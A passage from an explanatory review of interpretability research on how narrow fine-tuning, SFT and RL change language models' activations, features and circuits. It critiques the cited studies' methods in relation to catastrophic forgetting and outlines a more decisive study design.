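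Most of the features also worked in the model from before the narrow fine-tuning. That model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, but said they do once Kassem and colleagues added the feature's direction to its activations. The result was weaker for a model that had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, where the original model only talked more about animals in general. These tests show that the original model can respond to such a direction, but not that it ever produces one by itself. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, by contrast, had no effect on their base model.

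Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the new subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained to have the same kinds of traits. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this average to the model's activations, its responses became more like the fine-tuning data. For example, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

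An AI agent with these results was more than twice as successful at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying the specific details.

This constant shift may cause some of the forgetting. When the researchers removed it, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. Palit and colleagues similarly recovered old facts by removing a shift that the facts had in common. If the law firm trained its model only on contracts, a shift toward contract law might also affect how the model processes every chemistry question, and removing that shift might improve the answers.

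Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, although in some cases the models then learned the new material less well. The researchers suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting to data on a single topic. They warn that models fine-tuned on such data may not represent the effects of broader fine-tuning well. This warning also applies to the ten models in the *Delta-Crosscoder* study.

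### Activations that look nearly identical

Researchers often compare two models by measuring the cosine similarity of their activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Chopra fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model separately on each of four tasks, then used a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single model, to split the activations from before and after fine-tuning into features. The table compares an early layer with a late one in the 26-layer model.

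| Fine-tuned on | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools (only 50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

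Two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ in meaning. The angle between them is about 16 degrees, so if they have the same length, the difference between them is 28% of that length.

The feature scores, by contrast, may exaggerate the change. A feature is recorded as 0 unless its strength passes a threshold, so if the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.02 to 0.98 is recorded as a drop from 1.02 to 0. The autoencoder also learned its features from the model before this fine-tuning, so it may describe the later activations poorly. Chopra didn't test whether the changed features affected the model's answers, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. The results therefore show that high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model is unchanged, but they don't show how much of the model changed.

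Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupted more features in the early layer (30) than in the late layer (10). But the paper counted the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three of these directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. The table doesn't show safety training to be an exception, because features changed much more in the late layer (layer 22) after safety training too.

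### Circuits after reinforcement learning and supervised training

RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT in controlled experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, from ICML 2026, tests whether RL also leaves more of a model's circuits in place. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for the attention heads that produce its answers before and after training. Their method learns which heads' activations must be replaced with those from an altered question for the answer to change accordingly.

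The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit contained 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's contained 68%. Because the original circuit included more than half of the model's heads, a lot of overlap is expected by chance. A random set of heads as large as the SFT model's circuit would contain 46% of the original heads on average, and one as large as the RL model's would contain 51%. The overlap beyond chance is therefore about 6 percentage points for SFT and 17 for RL, so RL still retained more of the original circuit.

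According to the paper's methods section, the RL model was the SFT model trained further with RL, so comparing the two is not a clean test of one method against the other. If that description is right, RL may have restored some of the heads that SFT had displaced. In a separate series of measurements, the overlap for RL did rise, from 69.8% after one pass through the data to 72.5% after two, while for SFT it fell from 63.5% to 59.0%.

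Also, the circuit was for the science questions, not for any of the old abilities that the researchers tested for forgetting, so its loss of heads doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged the circuits behind common sense or coding. And the paper reports no second search on the unchanged model, which would show how much two searches differ without any fine-tuning between them.

One result conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of why RL forgets less. Compared with the SFT model, the RL model retained more of its old abilities even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The experiment covered only one model and one new task, so the result is more a reason to repeat it than a refutation of the explanation.

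### What a decisive study would need

These studies looked mostly at abilities that the fine-tuned model had kept, improved or just acquired. None followed the circuit for an ability that the model had lost, which is what the law firm would want to know about its model's chemistry ability.

A study that did so would need a list of perhaps several dozen abilities, chosen before fine-tuning. Some should be abilities the new task relies on, some should be unrelated to it, and some should be beyond the base model. The researchers would find the circuit for each, including its connections and feed-forward layers, and repeat the search on new prompts in the same unchanged model. They would then follow the circuits through fine-tuning at several learning rates, with SFT and RL starting from the same base model. They would count a difference as an effect of fine-tuning only if it was larger than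 the differences between the repeated searches.

Besides measuring overlap, the researchers would have to test what the components do, because the same heads can take on a different function. Copying activations from the base model into the legal model might bring back the chemistry answers, but the base model could be supplying the knowledge. Putting the legal model's versions of the chemistry components into the base model would be more informative. If the combined model still answered correctly, those components would still be performing their original function, and the fault would lie in how the rest of the legal model uses their output.

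If the combined model failed, the components might be damaged, or they might work only with the other parts that changed during fine-tuning. The model trained on Korean had the second problem, since restoring its original output embeddings made its forgetting worse. The researchers could distinguish these cases by running Zheng and colleagues' split test on the legal model, then checking whether the chemistry answers that return depend on the old circuit.
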